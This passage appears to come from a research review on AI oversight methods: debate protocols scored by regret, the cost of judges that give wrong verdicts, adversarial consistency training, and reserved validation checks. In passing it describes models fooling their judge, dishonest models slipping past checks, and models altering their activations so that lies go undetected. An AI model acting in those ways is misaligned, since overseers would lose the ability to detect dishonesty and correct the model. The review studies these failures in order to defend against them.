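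Scoring the Responder by its worst-case losses can't penalise this laziness, because in the worst case the Proposer always has the right answer and the good argument, so every possible Responder loses every round. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose scoring the Responder by its *regret*, which leaves out the rounds that no Responder could have won. The Responder's best strategy is then to disagree every time, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts.

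The second example compares opposed debaters with cooperative ones. On most questions, both debaters know that the answer is no, but the Proposer can't tell which of two arguments will survive an objection, so it expects to lose half of those rounds. One other question is easy, because its answer becomes clear after a single verdict. If the easy question keeps coming up, cooperative debaters make at most one mistake, but a Proposer that considers only its worst case can answer wrongly half the time, because it would lose half the rounds on the harder questions anyway.

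Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate may be promising. But both failures depend on judging the debaters only by their worst case. Debaters that tried to win as many rounds as possible against their actual opponent would avoid both failures. The cooperative version also assumes that both debaters want to find the truth, which is what a test of honesty has to establish.

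#### When the judge makes mistakes

The results about unreliable judges are more worrying because they apply even to cooperative debaters. Suppose the best learner would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, and the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts. For some problems, any learner can make a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. Lechner and colleagues give a method that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average for any problem. In ordinary learning from correct answers, $k$ wrong labels lead to about $k$ mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly.

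In one example, cooperative debaters make fewer than 9 mistakes on average with a perfect judge. If the judge gives an average of 100 wrong verdicts, they make at least 150. More rounds of training don't necessarily help, because each new wrong verdict can cause more than one wrong answer. The theory applies even if no one causes the judge's errors on purpose, but a debater that has learned to fool its judge would cause more of them.

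### Combining fixed rules with an opponent

A tester can choose the rules in advance and still search adaptively for inputs that break them. Training the model on those inputs amounts to solving

$$\min_f\;\max_{x:\,P(x)\text{ holds}}\; v\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

where the search looks for the largest violation and training reduces it. Minervini and Riedel tried this in 2018 on models that decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. One of their rules was that contradiction works in both directions, so a model that says A contradicts B must also say that B contradicts A. They searched for plausible sentences that badly violated such rules and trained the models to remove the violations. The number of violations fell sharply, but accuracy on the standard tests didn't always improve.

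The later experiments each contain only part of this combination. Fluri and colleagues searched for violations in chess but didn't train Leela on them. Irpan and colleagues trained their models, but with hints they had chosen in advance. An adaptive version would search for the hint that changes the model's answer most and then train the model to ignore it. This would make it harder for a model to pass by learning to ignore a few familiar hints, but a model that gave the same false answer with and without the hints would still pass.

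#### Keeping some checks out of training

Another option is to train a model in some other way and then use consistency only to validate it. In his reply to Burns, Christiano suggested that unsupervised methods were mostly useful for this. Adding whatever labels are available makes a method more likely to work, but a method that works only with labels may have overfitted to them. Christiano wasn't sure whether to train with consistency and validate with labels, or the reverse.

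CCS trains a probe for consistency without using labels, apart from the one bit that identifies which group of statements is true. Burns doubted that the reverse, finding that a probe trained on labels is consistent in ways people can check, would add much information.

A developer could also train on some consistency checks and reserve others for validation. The prompting experiment came close to this, since the negation prompt targeted one check and the researchers measured its effect on two more. But the reserved checks also lose value if the developer keeps using them to choose between models. If each dishonest version of a model has a 10% chance of passing, and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes. Choosing that version would undo much of the benefit of keeping the checks out of training.

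#### Letting the opponent see activations

The two proposals to give debaters access to their opponent's internals included no experiments, and the investigator in AuditBench did not debate or train the models.

In principle, an opponent with this access could expose a coherent falsehood by showing the judge that the model represents the bridge as having failed. But rewarding the model for winning such debates could weaken this evidence. A model that loses whenever its activations reveal a lie could win more often by telling the truth, or by changing its activations so that the opponent no longer recognises the lie. ACT shows that developers can train activations towards a target, although its purpose was to stop models from flattering the user. A developer could reduce the risk by using activations only to test the finished model, but then the opponent couldn't use them during training.
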